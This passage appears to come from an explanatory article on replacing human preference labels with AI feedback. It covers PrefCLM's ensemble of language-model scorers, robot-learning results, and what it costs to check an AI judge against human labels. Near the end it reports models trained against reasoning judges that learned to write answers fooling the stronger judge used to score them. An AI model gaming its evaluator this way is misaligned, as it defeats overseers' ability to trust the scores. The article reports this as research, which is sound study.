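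The programs use different scales, so the system divides each score by the total for the pair. It then splits each program's vote between A, B and "undecided", with a larger undecided share when the scores are close. With the setting used in the experiments, the undecided share is

0.3 · (1 − |a − b|),

where a and b are the rescaled scores. A and B divide the remainder in proportion to those scores.

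Suppose one program scores segments A and B as 8 and 2, and another scores them as 45 and 55. The first program's scores give 0.70 to A, 0.18 to B and 0.12 to undecided. The second's give 0.33 to A, 0.40 to B and 0.27 to undecided. To combine them, the system multiplies the shares, discards the combinations in which one program supports A and the other B, and rescales the rest. A ends up with 0.70, B with 0.25 and undecided with 0.05, so the label is A, whereas a simple vote would have been tied.

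Wang and colleagues compared PrefCLM with the benchmarks' own scripted teachers on six simulated tasks, using 600 to 5,000 queries per task and five runs. The results were similar on most tasks. PrefCLM did better at pressing a button and unlocking a door but did not beat the scripts at walking or running. Walking and running were scored with the reward function behind the script, which favours the script. On the running task, the robot trained with PrefCLM used both legs, while the one trained with the script hopped on its back leg.

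Performance improved as the crowd grew from one program to three and then ten, but it barely improved from ten to twenty, which is consistent with copies of one model sharing many errors.

PrefCLM can also adapt to individuals. Ten people described to a feeding robot's designers how it should move, and the language models revised their programs in response. The participants were more satisfied with the result than with the original policy or a version that used a single language model. The experiments show that language models can replace the expert who writes the script, but they don't show how the models compare with people who label clips, because Wang and colleagues did not train any policy on a full set of human comparisons.

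### How many human labels to keep

The case for replacing most human labels is strongest for ordinary text tasks, where AI judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, cost a small fraction as much and respond immediately. A reliable program check, where one exists, is usually better than an AI judge. Lambert says AI feedback has become the default, although companies do not publish what share of the labels for their latest models comes from people.

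Lambert also reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Part of that advantage may come from the prompts and user feedback that accompany the labels. People are also needed when the right judgment depends on information a general-purpose judge lacks, such as one company's standards or one patient's wishes. A few labels can help a lot if they cover the right items. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model trained on its own majority answers collapsed. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

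The AI judge also needs checking, and a second AI judge may not be enough. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to score them.

Checking an AI judge against human labels is affordable. If the judge agrees with people on about 75% of pairs, 800 human labels are enough to estimate that rate to within three percentage points with 95% confidence, which costs $240 at AlpacaFarm's price. The pairs have to come from the model's current output, because a judge's errors change as the answers improve. In another study from the review, a judge without an answer key caught 68% of the wrong answers written by weak models, but only 17% of those written by strong ones. Repeating this check ten times during a training run would take 8,000 human labels and cost $2,400.
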